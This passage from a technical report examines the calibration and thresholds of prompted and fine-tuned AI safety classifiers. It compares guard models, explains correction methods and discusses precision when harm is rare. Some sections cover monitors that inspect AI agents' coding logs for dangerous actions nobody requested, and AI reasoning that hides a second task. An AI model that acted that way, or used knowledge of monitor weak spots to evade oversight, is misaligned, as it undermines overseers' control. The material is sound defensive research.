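Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on all three measures, and its negative log-likelihood suggests that it made some errors with extremely high confidence. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones but had a higher ECE than either of the 2024 guards. Its "strict" setting, which counts borderline content as unsafe, may explain part of the higher ECE. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 0.24 on the harmless requests that look dangerous and 0.03 on chatbot replies from XSTest.

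Unlike the other models, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and tests whether they are easier to predict when the text is labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Every word then contributes to the score, which may be why the score rises more gradually as evidence accumulates. However, its ECE is only slightly lower than Llama Guard 3's, and the team that built LLaDA-Guard made the comparison.

ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the model and dataset are the same. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.198 for WildGuard on ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, while Lek and colleagues measured 0.080. Differences in data preparation or prompt templates may explain the gap.

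### Three ways to correct the scores

A developer can correct a classifier's scores without retraining the model. The three best-known corrections change the logit difference $d = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$ before the formula turns it into a score. Below, $b$ is a score that represents the classifier's bias, and $\text{logit}(b) = \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$.

| Correction | New logit difference | Data needed | Can it reverse a verdict at a threshold of 0.5? |
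|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $d/T$ | Labelled messages, to choose $T$ | No |
| Contextual calibration | $d - \text{logit}(b)$, where $b$ is the score of an input with no content | None beyond the prompt | Yes |
| Batch calibration | $d - \text{logit}(b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a batch | Unlabelled messages | Yes |

All three methods need the label probabilities, so they don't work with a model that returns only a verdict. With a fixed prompt, none of them changes the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. A developer who only wants the best single threshold and has labelled data to find it therefore gains nothing from them. They are useful when someone has to read the scores as probabilities, or when there is no labelled data for choosing a threshold.

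#### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logit difference by a constant $T$:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A difference of $d = 4$ gives a score of 0.98 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 4$. Values of $T$ above 1 pull every score towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled messages. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the sign of $d$, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. At a threshold of 0.8, however, a message with $d = 4$ would be flagged at $T = 1$ but not at $T = 4$, unless the developer also lowered the threshold.

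Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the Safety-Flag items and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, to between 0.035 and 0.051 for five of the models. Llama's fell only to 0.118, because a temperature can reduce its confidence without removing its bias towards "unsafe".

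After this correction, token probability still ranked errors better than verbalised confidence, and it was better calibrated for every model except OLMo. Verbalised confidence is therefore mainly useful when token probabilities are hidden or there is no labelled data.

Hu's results are close to a best case, because the temperature was fitted on about 700 items with the same mix of content as the test. Liu and colleagues ran a harder test, fitting each guard's temperature on the 450 prompts in XSTest and applying it to the other datasets. The average ECE on user requests fell from 0.285 to 0.263 for the first Llama Guard and stayed at 0.161 for Llama Guard 3. On chatbot replies, MD-Judge's average ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.145.

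Fitting the temperature on a small amount of matching data worked better. The table shows the ECE of three guards on WildGuard's test prompts, with temperatures fitted either on XSTest or on 100 items from WildGuard's training data.

| Guard model | No correction | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on 100 matching items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.268 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
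| Llama Guard 3 | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.164 |

An ECE of 0.16 is still poor, but the improvement shows that 100 labelled messages from the developer's own traffic are more useful than 450 from elsewhere.

#### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration comes from Zhao and colleagues, who wanted to correct the biases of few-shot prompts. In one of their examples, GPT-3 saw two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, and then the text "N/A" in place of a third. It gave "positive" a probability of 0.618. They argued that a text with no content should score 0.5, so the excess must come from the prompt and the model. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input, then renormalises. For a safety classifier this gives

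$$s' = \frac{s/b}{s/b + (1-s)/(1-b)}$$

Suppose the classifier gives an empty input 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", so $b$ is 0.1. A message that scores 0.3 then gets

$$s' = \frac{0.3/0.1}{0.3/0.1 + 0.7/0.9} = \frac{3}{3.78} \approx 0.79$$

The correction changes the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe". It effectively lowers the threshold from 0.5 to $b$, so the classifier now flags everything that scores above 0.1.

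Zhao and colleagues designed their method to make classifications more accurate, which they distinguish from calibration in the statistical sense. In their tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3, it raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Its main assumption is that an input with no content should score equally for every label. This suits film reviews, since an empty review is neither positive nor negative. It suits safety much less well, because an empty message is harmless, and the method would treat a classifier's correctly low score for it as a bias and remove it.

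Liu and colleagues tested contextual calibration on guard models, using a single space as the empty input. On user requests, it lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of five of the six guards, and they conclude that it works well there. But two of their seven datasets contain only harmful requests, and a correction that makes a guard flag more will always appear to help on those. Without those two datasets, the average ECE falls for only two of the six guards, from 0.197 to 0.178 for the first Llama Guard and from 0.197 to 0.152 for Aegis-Guard-Defensive.

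The problem is clearest with WildGuard, which had scored the space close to zero, so the correction made it flag almost anything. Its ECE fell to nearly zero on the two harmful datasets, but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation set and from 0.050 to 0.255 on XSTest. Aegis-Guard-Defensive had wrongly flagged the space, so the correction lowered its scores and helped. Contextual calibration therefore seems worth trying on a safety classifier that flags an empty message, but risky on one that doesn't.

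It also did badly on chatbot replies, where it raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards. MD-Judge's rose from 0.114 to 0.333. Liu and colleagues suggest that one empty input gives a poor estimate of the bias when the classifier has to read both a request and a reply.

#### Batch calibration

Batch calibration uses the same formula but sets $b$ to the classifier's average score over a batch of $M$ real messages:

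$$b = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i$$

This avoids the artificial empty input. However, it assumes that an unbiased classifier's scores would average 0.5, which is roughly true only if about half of the batch is harmful. In ordinary traffic, an accurate classifier might average 0.03. The correction would then raise a message's score from 0.05 to 0.63, and the classifier would flag it.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, which used each whole test set as the batch, batch calibration raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) of all six guards on user requests. The increase was largest on datasets with only harmful requests, where a high average score is correct. WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench's prompts rose from 0.063 to 0.306.

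The results on chatbot replies fit the same explanation. MD-Judge's ECE improved slightly on two datasets in which about half of the replies were harmful, from 0.109 to 0.099 and from 0.094 to 0.083. On WildGuard's replies, of which 17% were harmful, its ECE worsened from 0.077 to 0.229. A developer who knows roughly what share of the traffic is harmful could aim for that share instead of one half, but most developers don't know it in advance.

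### What happens as exemplars are added

None of the results on Safety-Flag or guard models show how exemplars affect calibration. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed early answer, from tests of Meta's first LLaMA models. The table gives the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy, then its ECE, on four ordinary classification tasks with different numbers of exemplars in the prompt.

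| Task | None | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 61%, 0.083 | 93%, 0.163 | 96%, 0.112 | 96%, 0.080 |
| News topics | 37%, 0.261 | 83%, 0.043 | 82%, 0.049 | 86%, 0.047 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 67%, 0.023 | 74%, 0.051 | 75%, 0.048 | 75%, 0.058 |
| Does it follow, contradict or neither? | 50%, 0.069 | 70%, 0.312 | 81%, 0.192 | 80%, 0.181 |

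The first exemplar greatly improved accuracy but made calibration worse on three of the four tasks. More exemplars lowered the ECE on two of those three, but it returned to its zero-shot level only on film reviews. The zero-shot ECE looks good partly because a model with near-chance accuracy and low confidence is well calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem as overconfidence, but on the film reviews the model must have been mostly underconfident. It was right 93% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of its ECE of 0.163. The rest, more than half, must come from verdicts that were more accurate than their confidence implied. This was a base model, and versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions or hold conversations were more accurate but less well calibrated.

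The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. With eight different film reviews in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.064. Repeating one review instead raised the ECE to 0.111 or 0.219, depending on how it was repeated.

Temperature scaling helped only a little on these few-shot prompts. For Llama 2 7B on film reviews, a separate temperature for each prompt lowered the average ECE only from 0.099 to 0.077, while scaling-binning lowered it to 0.010. This method fits a curve to the scores using labelled data, sorts them into ten bins, and replaces each score with its bin's average. But the scores then take only ten values, so a filter has few possible thresholds.

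A falling ECE can also hide growing overconfidence on some inputs. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding exemplars to question-answering prompts lowered the ECE but not a related measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The paper's explanation is that exemplars make a model steadier on questions it can answer but also raise its confidence on those it can't. For a safety classifier, the inputs it can't judge correctly would include the misleading messages that most need further review.

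#### Current models on toxic comments

The newest evidence comes from *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026), which tested three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash with few-shot prompts on up to eight classification tasks. As the number of exemplars grew, accuracy usually rose, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of Phi-4-mini, one of the small models, fell only slightly on average. On a safety task, detecting toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the ECE rose and fell without settling.

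The exemplars can also help correct the scores. They are already labelled, so the developer can compare each label with the model's prediction from the preceding exemplars. The prompt then serves as a tiny validation set, which a program can use to fit a temperature without more labelled data. Dhar and colleagues also trained a small network, CalibFormer, to estimate from the same record of right and wrong predictions how likely the next verdict is to be correct. They trained it once, on three other models and ten other datasets, and then applied it unchanged.

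The table gives the ECE on toxic comments with randomly chosen exemplars.

| Model | No correction | Temperature fitted on the exemplars | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.199 | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.152 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.104 | 0.070 | 0.034 |

Small models from 2025 and 2026 are therefore still poorly calibrated on toxicity when given exemplars, though simple corrections help a lot. CalibFormer's lead here may be slightly inflated because its training data included another toxicity dataset, ToxicChat. Sorting messages into WildGuard's 15 categories was harder, with an uncorrected ECE of 0.163 to 0.465. Dhar and colleagues didn't test Gemini on either safety task. On the four other tasks they gave it, CalibFormer cut its average ECE from 0.122 to 0.045.

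A temperature fitted on so few exemplars can also worsen calibration. Qwen3.5 was already well calibrated on a task about product reviews, with an ECE of 0.049, and the fitted temperature raised that to 0.070.

Subtracting a bias worked no better here than it had for most guard models. Dhar and colleagues tried a variant of contextual calibration that estimates the bias from the exemplars instead of an empty input. It raised Phi-4-mini's average ECE across the eight tasks from 0.257 to 0.278 and lowered its accuracy from 59% to 56%. Averaging the predictions over five orders of the exemplars, the remedy for order effects, lowered the average ECE to 0.214 and the ECE on toxic comments from 0.199 to 0.146. Averaging makes the scores less extreme when the verdict depends on the order, which reduces overconfidence. Fitting a temperature on the exemplars lowered the average ECE much more, to 0.091.

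The number of calls needed to find that temperature depends on the provider. Some APIs return the model's probabilities for every token in the prompt, so one call covers all the exemplars. Others return probabilities only for the answer, so each exemplar needs its own call. If every message gets the same exemplars in the same order, the developer has to make these calls only once.

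## Setting a threshold when harmful content is rare

Suppose a monitor screens a million conversations, 100 of which are harmful, and flags 90 of the harmful ones. If its false-positive rate is 1%, reviewers also receive about 10,000 harmless conversations, or about 1,000 if the rate is 0.1%.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
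| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

If $\pi$ is the harmful share of the traffic, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Half of the alarms will be real only if $F$ is about as small as $\pi R$, which is 0.009% here. The classifier in the report's first error table had a precision of 64% because one message in ten was harmful. In this traffic, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms for 80 real ones, a precision of 0.16%.

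If each flagged conversation takes two minutes to review, monitoring about a million conversations requires about 340 hours of review at a 1% false-positive rate and about 36 hours at 0.1%. A filter needs no reviewers, but at a 1% false-positive rate it blocks 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 90 harmful ones.

### What accuracy and AUROC hide

At a false-positive rate of 1%, this monitor is 99.0% accurate. A monitor that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate.

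AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harmful content is, but it barely reflects performance at strict thresholds. It equals the recall averaged over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight. A classifier could catch no harmful content at false-positive rates below 1% and still have an AUROC of almost 0.99. Recall at the highest false-positive rate the developer can tolerate is a more useful measure.

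A guard model can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful prompts at a low false-positive rate. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (April 2026), Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a guard model with 9 billion parameters, on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. ShieldGemma's AUROC was 0.939, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 30.4% of the harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 93.2% at the same rate.

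ShieldGemma's recall at 1% depended mostly on which harmless prompts were used. When they were ordinary instructions, recall was between 80% and 95%, depending on the source of the harmful prompts. When they came from XSTest, whose harmless requests look dangerous, recall fell to between 15% and 31%. ShieldGemma gave the harmful prompts the same scores in both comparisons, but the threshold had to be higher to avoid flagging XSTest's harmless requests, so most of the harmful prompts fell below it.

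A third of the harmless prompts in the combined test came from XSTest. Prompts like these are probably much rarer in most real traffic, so 30.4% may be too pessimistic for a general chatbot, though it could be about right for a forum on computer security. The XSTest figures are also imprecise, because 1% of 250 prompts is only two or three prompts, and the threshold depends on those few.

Comparing classifiers at their default thresholds can also mislead. Hu calculates the expected cost per item as $(1-\pi)F + \pi\lambda M$, where $\pi$ is the share of content that is harmful, $F$ is the false alarm rate, $M$ is the miss rate, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Of the six zero-shot models on Safety-Flag, OLMo 2 7B has the lowest expected cost when at most 5% of the content is harmful, because it raises the fewest false alarms, but flagging nothing would have a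 lower one. With 5% harmful content and $\lambda = 1$, the expected cost per item is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.05 for flagging nothing. When $\lambda$ is high enough for OLMo to do better than flagging nothing, Qwen2.5 32B does better than OLMo. When harmful content is rare, the developer therefore has to move the threshold, whichever model they use.

### What it takes to choose a threshold

To hold its false-positive rate to 0.1%, a classifier needs scores that separate the highest-scoring thousandth of harmless messages from the rest. Suppose it states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and gives 2% of harmless messages a score of 100. Flagging only the messages that score 100 then produces a false-positive rate of 2%, and the only stricter option is to flag nothing.

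*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) reports this problem in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model prompted zero-shot on nine safety datasets. With reasoning switched off and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall based on the model's stated confidence was zero on five of the nine datasets. Average recall was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities, even though the two generally ranked the messages in a similar order. Token probabilities can have the same ties if the developer's code rounds 0.9996 and 0.99999 to 1.00, so it's safer to store the difference between the logits.

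#### How many harmless messages

The developer also needs a held-out sample of harmless messages to measure the false-positive rate. The exemplars in the prompt can't serve as this sample because the model has already seen their labels and there are too few of them. With two harmless exemplars, the measured rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

If a classifier's actual false positive rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless messages will contain one false positive on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the rate when a sample contains exactly the expected number of false positives.

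| Harmless messages | False positives | 95% interval for the rate | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 25 to 5,600 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 480 to 1,840 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 810 to 1,220 |

The number of messages needed to estimate a rate $F$ to within a relative margin $\varepsilon$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2}{\varepsilon^2 F}$$

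Estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, requires about 96,000 harmless messages. Showing only that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000, provided that none of them produces a false positive, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. Both calculations assume that the sample resembles live traffic and that the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the sample.

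Labelling 100,000 messages by hand would cancel the main advantage of prompting, but the developer can skip most of the labelling when harm is rare enough. In the opening example, one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, so 100,000 unlabelled conversations contain about ten harmful ones. The developer can score them all and set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. The classifier will then flag 0.1% of traffic, and the false-positive rate can't be much above that.

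Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, matched flag rates in a similar way on comments from news sites. Crowd raters had called 7.6% of 1.25 million comments toxic. Language models given the raters' definitions, apparently without examples, flagged far more. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% and Qwen2.5 7B flagged 57%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample. To compare the models fairly, Yue and Vance also had each model flag the same number of comments as the raters had called toxic, starting with those it scored highest.

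Matching the rate sets the number of alarms but doesn't ensure that they are correct. All seven models that Yue and Vance tested tended to treat "you" as a sign of toxicity. Even at the matched rate, they flagged harmless comments with four or more words like "you" and "your" 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless comments with none. A single threshold can't correct this kind of error because it doesn't change how the model ranks comments.

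Measuring recall still requires labelled harmful messages. If a classifier catches 90 out of 100, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 82% to 95%. Finding 100 natural cases would mean searching a million conversations, so developers often write synthetic ones, which may be easier to catch. For example, the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode missed a much smaller share of synthetic data leaks than of real cases of overreach, although the two sets also tested different behaviour.

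### Reasoning before the verdict

A classifier that reasons in writing is often more accurate, but it can catch less harmful content at a strict threshold. Chegini and colleagues tested zero-shot models and a Llama 3 8B that they fine-tuned on safety data, each with and without reasoning. They computed the score from the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the point where the model gives its verdict. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, by up to 11% for fine-tuned models. The table shows average recall on the safety datasets at a false-positive rate of 1%.

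| Classifier | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, zero-shot | 30.6% | 16.8% |

Reasoning may reduce recall less in a prompted classifier than in the fine-tuned model. Chegini and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised Llama's recall by 8.2 points without reasoning and lowered it by 15.7 points with reasoning. Before fine-tuning, its recall must therefore have been about 32% without reasoning and 30% with it, a small difference. Reasoning lowers QwQ-32B's recall much more, so the effect on zero-shot classifiers seems to vary a lot between models.

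Their explanation is that reasoning pushes scores to the extremes, even when the verdict is wrong. They stopped the reasoning after each token and read the score. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" climbed from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average over many false positives climbed in the same way, though some of that was inevitable because they averaged only over messages that the model ended up flagging. The high final scores matter more, because a harmless message at 99% scores as high as many truly harmful ones, and a threshold high enough to exclude it excludes many of them too.

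Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found an even more extreme case among fine-tuned guards for text and images. In one guard that reasons before its verdict, 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one, and the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score in a single pass without reasoning, and its scores are spread out enough that the threshold can be adjusted.

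Those two guards have different base models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. An earlier paper, Na's *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), compared guards with and without reasoning on the same base model, at 1.24 and 3 billion parameters. Reasoning didn't measurably improve accuracy. It changed the guard's initial classification on only about 5% of inputs and used roughly 100 times the compute. Both models are small, and reasoning may help a frontier model more.

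#### Why reasoning can still raise AUROC

Martin and Roger found that their zero-shot Qwen3 classifiers had a higher AUROC when they reasoned first than when they answered in one token. Reasoning could still have lowered recall at strict thresholds. For example, losing 26 points of recall at every false-positive rate below 1% would lower AUROC by only 0.0026, while gaining 3 points at all other rates would raise it by about 0.03.

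The tasks also differ, because Martin and Roger's data include long transcripts of AI agents at work, which probably take more reasoning to classify than a single message does. Their reasoning classifier also used stated confidence, but that may not matter much. When Chegini and colleagues tested QwQ-32B with reasoning, average recall at 1% was similar for stated confidence (15.5%) and token probabilities (16.8%).

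Reasoning can help at a strict threshold if it removes nearly all the false positives. Chegini and colleagues also had models check whether answers were faithful to a source text. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B's recall at a false-positive rate of 1% was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its default false-positive rate on these questions was only 2.4%, so the threshold needed little adjustment. The fine-tuned Llama, by contrast, wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless items by default.

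A developer can therefore first check whether the false-positive rate of the reasoning classifier's plain verdicts meets the target. If it does, extreme scores do little harm. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, blocks on plain verdicts without a finely tuned threshold.

#### Getting usable scores from a reasoning classifier

Chegini and colleagues had the most success averaging the scores from the two modes. On the Covid-19 questions, the average reached a recall of 79.2%, higher than either mode alone, and on the other datasets it roughly matched the better mode. Their task was checking answers against sources, so a developer would need to test the method on safety data.

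On ToxicChat, two reasoning models had higher recall when a line in the safety prompt told them to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least, say, 90% certain. Recall with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Direct answers were still better overall at this false-positive rate, but adding the line takes almost no effort.

A third option is to run the reasoning several times and average the verdicts, which further improved Martin and Roger's classifier. Averaging ten yes-or-no verdicts gives eleven possible scores instead of two, but this helps only if the runs disagree. When Na resampled the reasoning guard's reasoning five times, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Averaging would therefore leave almost all of that guard's scores at zero or one while using five times the compute.

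### Sending uncertain cases to people

A developer can let the classifier decide only the cases it is confident about and defer the rest to a person or a stronger model, rather than settle every case with one threshold. The share of cases the classifier decides is called its coverage.

Hu measured how much this helps the zero-shot models on Safety-Flag. The middle columns show each model's error rate on all items, on the 80% it is most confident about, and on the 50% it is most confident about. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows the share of each model's errors that fall in the deferred half.

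| Model | 100% coverage | 80% coverage | 50% coverage | Errors in the deferred half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

Deferring half the items at random would leave the error rate on the rest unchanged and put 50% of the errors in the deferred half. OLMo and Llama do only somewhat better, so reviewers would spend much of their time on items the model had classified correctly, while many errors went unreviewed. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence. Fine-tuned guards can benefit from deferral too. When Na had ResponseGuard defer the half of the items it was least confident about,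 its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

Half of Safety-Flag is harmful, and deferral works differently when harm is rare. Deferring half of a million conversations would send 500,000 to reviewers, who might manage 1,000. Reviewing the least confident verdicts, which score near 0.5, would also waste their time, because a conversation that scores 0.97 is more likely to be harmful even though the classifier is more confident about it. With so little capacity for review, people should check the highest-scoring conversations first, and a filter should block automatically only above a second, stricter threshold.

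Deferral also can't catch harmful conversations that score low. In the opening example, a monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate leaves roughly 999,000 conversations unflagged, and ten of them are harmful. If reviewers checked 1,000 of the unflagged conversations at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one.

### Moving a threshold to a new policy or prompt

A threshold chosen on one kind of input may not suit another. In October 2026, Pham, Vu and colleagues tested this in *UNIGUARD* with a small guard fine-tuned on 1,000 safety cases, most of them rewritten in several formats, such as conversations and agent logs. They set a confidence threshold on held-out cases so that the guard would decide at least 80% of them and defer the rest. They then applied the same threshold to three outside benchmarks, one with agent logs in an unfamiliar format and two with policies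 the guard had never seen.

Without special training for calibration, the guard decided only 34% of the agent logs and 41% to 42% of the cases under new policies. A team that had planned to review 20% of cases would have received about three times as many. When Pham and colleagues trained the guard with a penalty for poorly calibrated confidence, and a larger one for overconfidence, the share of cases it decided stayed between 73% and 78%.

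The first version erred on the side of caution by deferring too many cases. Its F1 on the cases it decided was 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.67 to 0.82 for the version with calibration training. The second version may have accepted harder cases, so we can't tell from these figures which one is better at recognising its own errors. They do show that a threshold can miss its target by a wide margin when the policy changes, even if the model stays the same.

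Changing the exemplars can have a similar effect. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), two Qwen3 models predicted deaths among cancer patients from their notes. Adding randomly chosen examples of other patients to the prompt lowered the average AUROC from 0.858 to 0.809 for one model and from 0.871 to 0.855 for the other, but raised accuracy at the default threshold. The examples made the models worse at ranking patients but moved their scores to a better place relative to the threshold, so accuracy alone would have made the examples look helpful.

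The same thing could happen to a few-shot safety classifier, so the developer should reset the threshold after any change to the exemplars, policy wording or model. A developer with 100,000 unlabelled messages on file would rescore them and put the threshold at the same rank as before. At the prices given earlier for Claude Haiku 5.5, with a 400-token policy and four short exemplars, the input would cost about $5. Keeping the same rank holds the number of alarms steady, but recall may still have dropped, so the developer should also rescore the labelled harmful messages.

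## Comparison with fine-tuned classifiers

A developer who has labelled messages to test a prompted classifier could also use them to fine-tune a classifier. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using the labelled messages, so the messages don't have to fit in the prompt.

### Training a guard model

A guard model starts as an ordinary language model. The developer turns each labelled text into a classification prompt like the one about locked phones, with the correct label as the answer. For each prompt, the training program computes the loss

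$$L = -\ln P(\text{correct label})$$

and adjusts the weights to lower it. The model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.27 for the message about the father's phone. If the developer's label is "unsafe", the loss is 1.31, and it falls to 0.11 once training has raised the probability to 0.9. Martin and Roger train their classifiers this way, and only the single label token counts towards the loss. They leave the original weights alone and train small extra matrices beside them, a cheap method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

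Language models often write the training texts too. For a set of conversations about computer crime, Martin and Roger had a model invent 10 kinds of user and 200 scenarios, then write batches of 15 dialogues for their combinations. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the 53,333 dialogues against the policy, and filtering on its grades left 46,623. Martin and Roger instructed the model writing the dialogues to avoid grey areas, so the set gives a classifier few borderline cases to learn from. This is the opposite of OpenAI's advice on exemplars.

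Many fine-tuned safety classifiers are trained on one fixed list of harms. A middle course between these and prompted general-purpose models is to train a single model on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt, so that it learns to apply whichever policy it is given. Llama Guard partly did this in 2023, since it could classify content using categories that weren't in its training data. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-safeguard, training its gpt-oss reasoning models to work from a whole written policy.

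### What training on many policies adds

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with the models they were fine-tuned from. In the first column of results, each prompt contains several policies, and an answer counts as correct only if the model gets all of them right. The other two columns give F1 on public datasets.

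| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Guard training added 11 to 14 points on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, but only 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public datasets. OpenAI doesn't say whether the test policies also appeared in training, so familiarity may explain part of the larger gain. It also doesn't say whether the policies contained examples. On ToxicChat, where the prompt was short, the much larger gpt-5-thinking beat both guards without guard training.

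OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from a policy. It recommends the model to developers who don't have enough samples to train a classifier for each risk.

In more recent guards, too, training mostly lets a small model perform about as well as a larger one. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard with 4 billion parameters scored 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, while Gemma 4 26B scored 88.8 with no guard training. A different *AdaGuard* (2026), published a month earlier by another team, describes an 8-billion-parameter guard that beat every model it was compared with, including commercial ones, but on a test set the team had built itself.

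Guards that accept custom policies can also apply them badly. Zhang and colleagues tested three other such guards on SafePyramid, giving them one rule at a time. With independent rules, FlexGuard produced a fully correct list of violations in 26.7% of cases, DynaGuard in 6.5% and ShieldLM in none, compared with 47.8% for zero-shot GPT-5.5. If errors are independent across the roughly 16 rules, accuracy per rule is about 92% for FlexGuard, 84% for DynaGuard and 95% for GPT-5.5.

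### How far training carries over to new tasks

Martin and Roger directly measured how much a classifier gains on one task from training on another. They used zero-shot prompts with Qwen3 models of 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. The target task was to detect, from the log of an AI agent's coding work, whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody asked for. The logs come from ControlArena, a collection of simulated work environments. The training data came from two environments and the test data from two others, so even classifiers trained "in-domain" had to generalise a little.

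Training only on the conversations about computer crime recovered 75% of the gain from in-domain training:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{adjacent}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{untrained}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{in-domain}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{untrained}}} \approx 0.75$$

For example, if the untrained model scored 0.70 and in-domain training raised that to 0.90, training on computer crime would raise it to 0.85. The computer-crime set is more than ten times as large as the ControlArena set, so an equal number of computer-crime examples might recover less of the improvement. Less similar training data helped less on this task.

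Only part of the gain from fine-tuning is knowledge about harm. A model trained only to tell positive film reviews from negative ones became surprisingly good at spotting AI reasoning that hid a second, unrelated task. Martin and Roger attribute part of this improvement to the untrained model's very poor calibration on the hidden-task dataset. Training may partly teach a model how to express a judgement in one token.

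Adjacent data also helps a developer who has some in-domain examples. Adding computer-crime conversations to the ControlArena training set kept improving performance on the agent logs, even when the added data outnumbered the original by 14 to 1.

The benefit carried over to other formats. Single-token training on computer crime raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when the model reasoned before giving its verdict, even though the training contained no reasoning. Training on the agent logs also made the model more likely to mention the dangerous action when asked to summarise a log, which matters for monitors built on summaries.

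#### Two ways the trained model ignores its prompt

Both failures happen because the model infers the rule from its training data and stops reading the prompt closely.

The first is overflowing, in which the category widens. After training with a prompt that asked only about cyber attacks, the model also flagged chemical harms and misinformation. This might not matter much for a general safety filter, but a monitor that sends computer crime to one team and chemical weapons to another would send some cases to the wrong team.

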